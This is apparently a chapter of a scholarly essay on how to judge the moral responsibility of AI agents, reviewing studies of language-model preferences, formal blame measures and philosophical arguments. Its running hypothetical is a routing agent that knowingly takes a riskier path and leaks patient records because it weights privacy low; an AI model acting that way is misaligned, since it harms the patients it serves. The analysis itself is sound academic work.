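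A judge should keep the agent's values separate from the values used to judge it. An agent that counts only the clinic's losses has a value structure, but the judge should still count the patients' losses when deciding how bad the choice was, and should find out who told the agent to leave them out.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also ran the best-known test of whether language models have values at all. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders and counted how often a model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these numbers until they matched the model's choices as closely as possible under this formula:

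P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, whereas coin-flipping would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably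 didn't intend.

Other work casts doubt on how stable such preferences are. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can say it is indifferent. A forced choice may make a slight leaning look like a firm preference, and asking the question in both orders does not fix this.

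Preferences also depend on how researchers measure them and on the model's job. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. The general results therefore support the claim that large models can rank outcomes, but are poor evidence of how a particular agent ranked two outcomes while routing medical records.

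### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A coherent ranking matters little to responsibility if it does not influence conduct. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for this influence in seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices, and it predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund something it had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a certain country. A panel of other models judged the work without seeing this promise.

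Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which was indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because when the prompt directly asked them to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without that request. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

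But rewarding good writing is different from offering a choice between outcomes. A translator may work no better when her fee goes to charity, yet still choose the option that protects the patients. The experiment also gives some evidence that values affect conduct. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no such consequence, even excluding outright refusals.

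*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) came closer to real choices by requiring 20 models from ten providers to perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, and all were strongly averse to material that rated high for "uncomfortable truth". This could matter, for instance, if an agent has to tell a clinic that the clinic's instruction is dangerous.

### Noticing what matters

An agent that gives privacy a high weight can still do harm if it doesn't notice that "attachment 4" contains test results. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, giving reasons for them, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. They compared answers from six models with answers from members of the public, and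 almost 600 people judged pairs of answers in each of two experiments.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities, and four did better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human answer. The standard was fairly high because the researchers had picked the best human answer for each case.

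For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than the public at finding those features. By the same conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would win about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek V3's 47%. The other three models did not differ significantly from the public. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate moral competence because whoever writes a tidy case has already picked out what matters.

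The result has some weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the new cases, which may have made them easier for OpenAI's models. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so the test may not detect expertise.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases by making morally irrelevant changes. The changes often affected how many features a model listed but had much less effect on which ones. This is an encouraging sign of consistency, though a model that consistently overlooked the same feature would also do well.

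A stricter definition of moral competence would require more than any of these tests measure. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But a judge can't use that definition to decide whether an agent is responsible, because it already includes responsibility.

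### Judging responsibility and acting on the judgement

If a model's values resemble ours, it should be able to identify who is to blame for a harm. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong et al., 2026) tests 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The leader knows workers are cleaning one of them but orders a strike on it anyway, and the workers are injured. The models had to rate the responsibility and blame of the general, the leader and a soldier as high, medium, low or none.

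The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human rating just 58% of the time, even though Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both of their human experts agreed. They could also usually tell from the internal states of five small models whether a character in the text had acted intentionally and whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm. When they altered these states to strengthen either feature, the models tended to assign more responsibility and blame, as psychological theory predicts for people. So the models' verdicts depend partly on the right considerations, even if they often differ from human verdicts.

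A model may also agree with people about responsibility but draw a different practical conclusion. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a harmful habit such as heavy drinking or smoking. They tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. On a five-point scale, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. But 67.6% of the people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and those without it 24.7%. Most configurations nearly always chose at random.

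Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a commitment to fairness rather than a failure to connect judgement with action. The models rated allocation by past behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people, and they still preferred a random choice when the researchers reworded that option. Most of the models that had rated the patient highly responsible acknowledged this in their written reasoning but gave priority to equal treatment. Written reasoning can misrepresent what produced a choice, but here it agrees with the separate ratings. Many people would also defend the models' view, so anyone judging an agent shouldn't conclude that it lacks values just because its values are unusual.

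### Finding the weight a particular agent gives to a leak

The routing agent might likewise call a leak of medical records terrible and still take path A, because it thinks overriding the clinic's instruction would be worse. Asking it about its values won't settle which it considers worse. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These estimates described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

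Investigators can apply the same idea to a single agent by rerunning the routing decision on a simulated network. They raise path A's leak rate step by step and note the rate p at which the agent takes each path half the time. At p, the two paths should be equally bad by the agent's values. If L is the weight it gives a leak, then p × L = 0.001 × L + 5, so L = 5 ÷ (p − 0.001). An agent that switches at 0.6% gives a leak a weight of 1,000 units. One that switches at 2.6% gives it only 200, which explains why it would knowingly take path A at 2%.

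The calculation assumes that the agent believes the leak rates and rates the harm of the delay at 5 units. To separate the agent's concern for patients from its obedience, investigators should repeat the test without the word "fastest" in the instruction. If the switching point falls from 2.6% to 0.6%, the agent weighed leaks properly but gave the instruction too much weight. If it stays at 2.6%, the agent meets the values condition but undervalues patients' privacy. If an agent still takes path A at a leak rate of 50%, even though it predicts the leaks correctly and no instruction favours speed, its values probably don't cover this harm.

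## Calculating degrees of responsibility and blame

Two software agents can both pass the tests of control, foresight and values and still differ in how responsible they are for a harm. One may have made a leak slightly more likely, for example, while the other made it almost certain. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proposed formulas to quantify these differences. The arithmetic is usually simple, but someone has to decide which alternatives were open, whose beliefs count and how burdensome a precaution would have been.

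### How close an act came to being decisive

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, began with an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, because he would still have won if any one voter had switched. But it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change to the other votes. The more changes this takes, the lower the degree of responsibility:

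degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes that would make the act decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch to make the result 6–5, after which one more switch changes the winner. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, k is 0 for each of his six voters, and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted against him have a degree of 0, because their votes did not help him win.

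This measures causal responsibility, since it ignores what the voters knew or wanted. In the 6–5 election the degrees add up to 6, so they aren't shares and nobody could use them to divide a bill for damages. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which changes the investigator allows. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her degree is 1. But Billy never misses, so a scenario in which he throws, Suzy doesn't and the bottle survives may seem unrealistic. If the investigator rules it out, he has to imagine that Billy didn't throw either, which counts as one change and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2.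 The same choice arises with software when a second program was about to do what the first one did.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) contains a more extreme case, in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes evenly between the two candidates, the second voter's vote becomes decisive after one change, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the first voter has to cast all 1,000 for the same candidate, the second voter's vote can never be decisive, so its degree is 0.

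Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting acts so that larger contributions count for more. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would bring it down. Each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2 without weights, but the degrees become 0.9 and 0.1 with them. If the porch falls only under both loads together, each act is necessary for the collapse, so both degrees are 1 with or without weights. Chockler and Halpern overlook this in their own version of the example, where the porch can bear 999 pounds and so falls only under both loads.

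### Adding what the agent believed

Chockler and Halpern calculate blame from the agent's degree of responsibility and its beliefs. They take every situation the agent considered possible before it acted, work out the agent's degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighting each by how likely the agent thought that situation was.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which is which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his shot would kill.

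The result depends on which beliefs go into the average. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, who dies of a side effect. If she had no idea that the drug could be dangerous, her degree of blame is 0 by her own beliefs. A lawyer may argue that she should have known about the side effect and measured the patient's blood pressure. Her degree of blame is high by the beliefs she would then have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs and does not specify which to use.

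### How much the choice raised the risk

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives an agent could have chosen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, brought in both. Their degree of blameworthiness compares what the agent did with something else it could have done:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

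δ is how much more likely the harm was with the agent's action than with the alternative, or 0 if it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost, or 0 if it would have cost less. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree is the highest figure any of them produces.

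The formula includes a cost term because people don't usually blame someone for refusing an enormous sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the extra cost is close to N, so Bob's degree of blame is close to 0.

For the routing agent, choosing path A over path B raised the chance of a leak by 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019, and path B would have cost 5 units more. With N = 100, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is

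0.019 × (100 − 5) / 100 = 0.01805

The agent could also have withheld the records, which would have eliminated the 2% risk. If that would have cost 40 units, the figure is 0.02 × 60/100 = 0.012. This is lower than 0.01805, so the comparison with path B still determines the agent's degree.

N has no established correct value. If the two paths are the only options, N = 10 gives a degree of 0.0095 and N = 1,000 gives about 0.0189. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. A judge who compares two agents in the same situation should at least use the same N for both.

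These figures assume that the agent knew the published leak rate. Its out-of-date record gave both paths a 0.1% chance of a leak, so δ is 0 and the degree is 0 whatever the value of N. If the judge decides that the agent should have read the security notice, the judge uses the published rate instead, and the degree is 0.01805 again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this substitution, and would use it for a driver who has had several beers and believes he is safe, and for a doctor too lazy to read a drug's warnings. A judge therefore has to decide whether the agent's ignorance was its own fault before using the formula.

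### What a degree of 0.018 means

The degree of 0.018 is low mainly because leaks were rare on both paths, so it does not show that the agent was hardly to blame. It also describes the choice as it stood before the transfer, so an agent that took path A has the same degree whether or not its records leaked.

Chockler and Halpern show how much the damage attributed to someone can change once the harm has happened. In an example they take from Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises the chance that his neighbour Glenn will catch a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so beforehand the spraying costs him $30 on average. If Glenn then catches a cold, Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, because 20 of every 30 people who would catch one after the spraying would have caught it anyway. Joe's share of the $300 is therefore $100.

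The change is much larger for the routing agent. Before the transfer, choosing path A added 1.9 percentage points to the risk. If the records leaked on path A, there is at least a 95% chance that path B would have kept them safe, because at most one in twenty leaks on path A could also have happened on path B. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Cushman, who found in 2008 that people judge how wrong an action was largely by what the agent believed, but also consider what it caused when deciding on punishment. The degree of 0.018 is relevant to whether the choice was wrong, and the 95% to whether it caused the harm.

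The formula leaves out the 1,000 units of harm from a leak. It uses only the values that weigh the alternatives, so the agent's degree would still be 0.01805 if the leaked file had been the canteen menu instead of the medical records. A judge could multiply the degree by the harm, which gives about 18 units for the records and almost nothing for the menu, but somebody would have to supply the figure for the harm.

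The formula also gives a surprising result in Frankfurt's example. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Jones is certain that Black would have succeeded, δ is 0 and so is his degree of blameworthiness, although he caused the death and meant to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and note that such certainty is rare in real life. But even if Jones is 99% sure, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.01, which seems far too low for a poisoner. Similarly, a shop could bring its pricing agent's blameworthiness close to 0 by telling it that a standby program would raise the price anyway.

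### Intention and praise

The degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on the agent's purpose, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have chosen differently had its action made no difference to that thing. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus. By this test, a routing agent that took path A for its speed intended to save time but did not intend the leak, because it would have taken path A even if leaks were impossible.

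The verdict on intent can depend on whether the model treats two outcomes as separate events. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. The person intended the man's death if the model treats the collision and the death as a single event, but intended only the collision if it treats them as two. The same applies to an agent that deletes customers' files to free up storage, since its developers could list the deletion and the customers' loss as one event or two.

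Praise has to be calculated differently from blame. If Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, the blameworthiness formula would give Bob a degree of 1 for Tom being alive. To avoid praising people for doing the obvious thing, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a default, such as doing nothing, and give praise only for intended outcomes. A greater sacrifice deserves more praise, unless an action requiring less sacrifice would have worked as well.

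### When no single agent made a difference

Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all do it and the fish die out. For each fisherman, δ is close to 0. A judge can't correct this by substituting better beliefs, because the fishermen's predictions were correct. A hundred software agents could crash a hospital's booking system in the same way if each sent a few too many requests.

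Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, think the fishermen are clearly to blame as a group, so they calculate a degree of blame for the group first. Their formula has the same form as the one for individuals, but δ compares the actual risk with the risk if the group had coordinated, and the extra cost includes the cost of coordinating. The group's degree is low if no two fishermen speak the same language, and high if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

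Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's degree among its members using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. They add the members one at a time, note how much each one raises the group's degree, and average each member's contribution over every possible order.

Suppose two backup agents start copying files at the same hour and crash a hospital's network. Acting alone, agent 1 could have done a little to prevent the crash, so its degree alone is 0.2. Agent 2 could have done nothing alone, so its degree is 0. Together they could easily have prevented the crash, and their joint degree is 0.8. If we start with agent 1, it adds 0.2 and agent 2 adds 0.6. If we start with agent 2, it adds 0 and agent 1 adds 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.3 for agent 2.

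These figures are real shares, since they add up to the group's 0.8. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, only the Shapley value divides the blame in a way that has certain desirable properties. But someone still has to estimate how much coordination would have cost, and it is unclear whose beliefs should count as the group's.

### Responsibility without probabilities

Logicians have developed definitions of responsibility that don't use probabilities or costs. Parker and colleagues distinguish active, passive and contributive responsibility. The first two come from *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014), which also uses responsibility to analyse emotions such as guilt and pride.

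An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the other agents did. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while the other agents acted as they did. Neither kind of responsibility applies to an unavoidable outcome, such as the sunrise.

Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, where two would have been enough but one would not. No man is actively responsible, because he couldn't have pushed the car off alone, or passively responsible, because the other two would have managed without him. Parker and colleagues therefore add contributive responsibility, adapted from Braham and van Hees's 2012 idea of causal contribution. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the group's actions would not have guaranteed it without the agent's. Any two of the men form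 such a group, so all three are contributively responsible. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other man has to stop pushing before his own push becomes decisive.

Parker and colleagues prove that if an outcome was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. This doesn't guarantee that somebody is to blame for every avoidable harm, because contribution is only causal. Braham and van Hees treat causal contribution as just one of the conditions for moral responsibility.

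The agentive variants add a condition on what the agent knows. For agentive active responsibility, the agent's actions must guarantee the outcome in every situation the agent considers possible. For the passive and contributive forms, the agent only has to consider the outcome possible. The agents in this model always meet this weaker condition, because they know what everyone can do and treat every plan the others could follow as possible.

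Parker and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two vehicles at a junction. Vehicle 1 doesn't know whether vehicle 2 has already crossed. In each of two rounds, a vehicle can move or wait, and the vehicles collide if both try to cross in the same round. If both move in the first round and collide, vehicle 1 is passively and contributively responsible, because it could have waited a round. It is not actively responsible, because vehicle 2 could have waited too. If both instead wait in both rounds, they don't collide, but vehicle 1 is actively responsible for failing to cross. It is also agentively responsible, because it knew that waiting twice would guarantee that failure.

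### Choosing a plan by the responsibility it could bring

An agent can use these definitions before it acts. It anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in at least one situation it considers possible. Parker and colleagues suggest that agents choose plans that avoid anticipated responsibility for harmful outcomes.

Their coordination theorem explains why this might work. If every agent follows a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for a certain harm, the harm will not happen unless it was inevitable. The agents don't have to communicate, and none needs the power to prevent the harm alone. At the junction, a vehicle that waits in both rounds can't collide with anything, so it anticipates no responsibility for a collision.

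However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that suitable plans exist. Suppose vehicle 1's goal is to cross without a collision. If it moves in the first round, vehicle 2 may move at the same time. If it waits and then moves, vehicle 2 may do the same, and if it waits twice, it never crosses. Each plan can fail in a situation where another plan would have succeeded, so without a rule about which vehicle goes first, vehicle 1 anticipates passive responsibility for failure whatever it does.

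A more serious weakness is that the model does not distinguish between possible and likely outcomes. A leak is possible on both path A and path B, and in either case the routing agent could have prevented it by acting differently. The agent therefore anticipates passive responsibility for a leak on both paths and can avoid that responsibility only by holding the records back. The definitions give it no reason to prefer a 0.1% risk to a 2% risk. Parker and colleagues agree that requiring the outcome to be reasonably likely would be more intuitive, but they leave this change to future versions of the model.

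The model also needs someone to list the good and bad outcomes beforehand, and it does not represent what an agent should have known. Parker and colleagues consider only agents that always treat the true situation as possible, so they do not cover an agent that wrongly rules it out because it never checked a database.

These definitions can also be hard to apply. To decide whether an agent was passively responsible, a computer has to search for another plan that would have prevented the outcome. This problem is NP-complete, meaning a computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Anticipating passive or contributive responsibility is also NP-complete. Deciding afterwards whether an agent was contributively responsible may be even harder, because the computer may have to examine many of the groups the agent belongs to, and in a team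 of 20 there are 524,288 of them for each agent.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also hard to compute in large models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree is much easier to compute once somebody has listed the possible situations and actions. With two paths, the calculation takes a few seconds by hand, but a realistic model of a large network could contain an enormous number of situations.

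### Predicting how people assign blame

Other researchers try to predict the judgements people actually make. In *A Computational Model of Moral and Legal Responsibility via Simplicity Theory*, Sileno, Saillenfest and Dessalles suggest that responsibility has a basis in human cognition, because every society uses the idea. Their 2017 model builds on simplicity theory, which explains people's reactions to events by how complex the events are to bring about and to describe.

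According to the Simplicity Theory website, an action counts as more intentional the more its outcome mattered to the person who acted, and less intentional if the link between action and outcome was uncertain or the person acted inadvertently. Moral judgement works the same way, except that the observer's values replace the actor's. All these quantities describe the situation before the action.

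The theory measures complexity in bits. If an outcome has probability p, one can take the complexity of the causal link to be log₂(1/p), which is about 5.6 bits for a 2% chance and 10 bits for a 0.1% chance. An observer who thinks leaks are terrible starts with a high number and subtracts 5.6 if the routing agent knew the published rate, or 10 if it relied on the old record. The old record therefore weakens the observer's blame but may not remove it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula removes the blame because the formula compares path A with path B, and the old record showed no difference between them.

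The main methods give these results for the agent that took path A, assuming the records leaked and would have been safe on path B.

| Measure | Agent knew the 2% rate | Agent believed the rate was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blameworthiness, with N = 100 | 0.01805 | 0 |
| Agentive passive responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Bits subtracted for the uncertain link | 5.6 | 10 |

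Simplicity theory also predicts who will blame whom. Sileno (2017), in *A computational model of responsibility*, cites experiments with a trolley problem set in a flooded mine. People were more willing to blame someone for an action when the outcome was more severe, when they were closer to the victims, and when the outcome followed more directly from the action. The theory can account for all three effects. Severity and closeness increase the observer's concern about the outcome, and a more direct link means less is subtracted from that concern.

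But explaining why someone assigns blame doesn't necessarily justify it. A receptionist who knows the clinic's patients may blame the routing agent more than a stranger would for the same leak, and a fair judge should try to discount that difference. The theory treats the observer's values as given, so it can't show that one observer's verdict is better than another's.

*A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (2023) gives more attention to character. It starts from the idea that people judge responsibility by what an action caused and by what it reveals about the person who did it. The researchers modelled both judgements with the same planning program and tested it in two experiments with animated scenes, including simple cases of helping and hindering.

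People don't always give mental states the same weight, so it is hard for any fixed formula to match their judgements. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this weight depends on whether people are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. It also varies with time pressure, culture, the relationship between the people involved and the type of wrong, such as harm or impurity. Kupfer and colleagues explain this variation with a model of the costs and benefits of taking mental states into account.

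A judge who wants to treat similar agents alike should therefore choose the measure before looking at the case and publish the inputs with the result. For the routing agent, the judge would list the two leak rates, the 5-unit delay, the value of N and the reason for using the published rate instead of the one the agent believed.

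## Whether the three conditions are enough

Suppose investigators find that the routing agent had read the security notice and could have taken path B. It counted a leak of patient records as a loss of only 200 units, so it knowingly took path A. By the three-part test, it has agentive responsibility for the leak.

Sileno and Zurek accept that meeting the three conditions may not make a program a moral agent. Many philosophers would say that blaming the routing agent makes no more sense than blaming a modem, though for different reasons. Some would say that it feels nothing or that nobody can punish it, and others that engineers shaped its character, that its goals belong to other people, or that it never commits itself to anything. The three conditions don't test for any of these things.

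### Feeling and moral understanding

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. It winces when it touches a hot stove, but it feels no pain. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies this idea to ethics. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble such beings in some of their functions, since they influence whom companies hire and whom courts send to jail. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

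1. A moral agent governs itself, responds to moral reasons and answers to others for how it treats them.
2. Responding to moral reasons requires valuing something, and only a being that feels can value anything.
3. There is not enough evidence to think that algorithms feel.
4. We therefore have no good reason to regard algorithms as moral agents or as morally responsible.

The second premise is the controversial one. Véliz imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it did so for the reason she gave. People don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But Véliz argues that for something that has never felt anything, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with a number for their weight. This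 describes the routing agent well, because the 200 units may be its entire concern for the patients.

Some of Véliz's supporting claims are out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody could persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people could only program it, but a language-model agent often changes its plan when someone types a reason. She could answer that the typed reason is just another instruction to the agent, so the second premise still needs a separate reply.

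In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency requires having information available for memory and reasoning, but doesn't require having experiences. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country may take her passport to Zurich because of this belief, without any accompanying feeling. Someone who knew everything about pain except how it feels would still know that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know what one's obligations are.

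For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give it in their own words and reach the right conclusion in a similar case. A judge could test the routing agent for these abilities by asking it why a leak to a patient's employer is worse than a leak to another hospital, then giving it a new case about school records.

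Semler also points out that people understand why it is wrong to harm an octopus, even though they can't imagine what an octopus feels. Véliz would answer that people have at least felt pain themselves and can extend their understanding from there. Semler doubts that this explains much, because having been sad doesn't teach anyone what depression is like. But Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative.

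Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must have states such as beliefs and intentions, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. One argument is that people competently identify moral agents without knowing who is conscious. Because an opponent can reply that we do know other humans are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. This restriction weakens the argument, since there are few agreed examples of non-human moral agents that people could have competently identified.

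The three-part test doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because it requires only that the agent rank outcomes. Whether moral responsibility requires feeling depends largely on what blame is. Feeling seems to add little if blaming an agent means judging that it ignored a moral reason it could have followed. But if blame is also a demand for remorse, an agent that feels nothing can never meet it. Semler accepts that the argument won't convince people who treat emotions as central to responsibility.

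Véliz also worries that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to keep investigating those people, but it isn't evidence about whether the algorithm is a moral agent, because two burglars can both be responsible for the same burglary.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considers weapons that choose their own targets and asks whether people could try such a machine for a war crime. He thinks not, for these reasons:

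1. Someone who is morally responsible is a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. Punishment can be fitting only if we can conceive of punishing the agent.
3. To punish an agent is to make it suffer.
4. No machine that exists or that anyone is planning can suffer in the required way.
5. No such machine is therefore morally responsible.

Sparrow considers penalties an army could impose on a robot, such as docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. These might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but he denies that they would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Hearing that the robot had friction in its gears or could no longer play chess online would not console a victim's family. The suffering would have to be serious enough that, if the robot turned out to be innocent, people would feel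 they had wronged it and owed it compensation. But a robot like that would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

The first premise ties blame too closely to punishment. A woman can blame her brother for forgetting their mother's birthday and only want him to ring their mother. Semler makes a similar point about praise. Praise meant to make an agent happy is wasted on one without feelings, but that agent may still deserve credit for doing the right thing for the right reason.

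The third premise leaves out correction and deterrence. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly a way of correcting errors. When others criticise us, guilt leads us to revise how we represent the situation in which we chose badly. A robot could have a mechanism that does the same, so that criticism improves its later choices. Deterrence might also work if an agent took more care after reading that the operator withdraws permissions from agents that leak records. The evidence for this is weak so far. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did no better work when winning would bring about an outcome they ranked highly.

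Sparrow could reply that correcting an agent is not punishing it, any more than a mechanic punishes faulty brakes. That seems right, and a judge shouldn't call retraining punishment. But the argument still depends on the first premise. His own comparison with child soldiers also suggests that suffering is not what matters most. These children can certainly suffer, but he says people should not punish them because they don't grasp the full moral significance of what they do.

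His argument does show that retribution against today's machines would be pointless. That matters to a victim who wants the wrongdoer to suffer, but it doesn't settle whether the routing agent chose wrongly or deserves criticism for its choice.

### Values that somebody else installed

Carla is a generous accountant. One night, without her knowledge, a surgeon alters her brain so that she cares only about money. The next morning she steals from a client. She controls what she does, foresees the client's loss and weighs it against her gain, so she meets all three conditions. Yet most people would hesitate to blame her and would want to hold the surgeon responsible.

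In 2019 the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä compared designed agents with people whom others have manipulated. They concluded that a robot's history would undermine its responsibility even if it had every ability a moral agent needs. The objection requires both that manipulation can excuse someone whose present abilities are intact and that designing an agent is relevantly like manipulating a person.

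Gudmunsen largely agrees, arguing that artificial agents normally can't both be autonomous and respond adequately to moral reasons. An agent that responds well by deferring to other people's moral judgements isn't autonomous, just as a man who rings his priest before every decision isn't. Design usually undermines autonomy too, though Gudmunsen allows that some kinds of design may not. Gudmunsen recommends letting artificial agents evolve, as humans did, so that they acquire a moral nature of their own.

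Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think only a person's present make-up matters. They have to say that Carla is to blame on her first morning as a thief, which is hard to accept. The second premise is easier to dispute. Carla had values of her own before the surgeon replaced them, while a newly built agent has no earlier values for its developers to override. The agent is more like a child whose parents plan her character from birth, and people hold such children responsible once they grow up. But parents have much less control than developers, and a child meets other people who may change her mind.

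Developers don't choose all of a language model's values either, as GPT-4o's unequal weighting of lives in different countries suggests. This makes the developers less like the surgeon, but it doesn't make the values the model's own. If a falling roof tile, rather than the surgeon, had changed Carla's character, she would have had no more say in the change. The proposal to let agents evolve has the same problem, because animals don't choose the instincts they get from natural selection.

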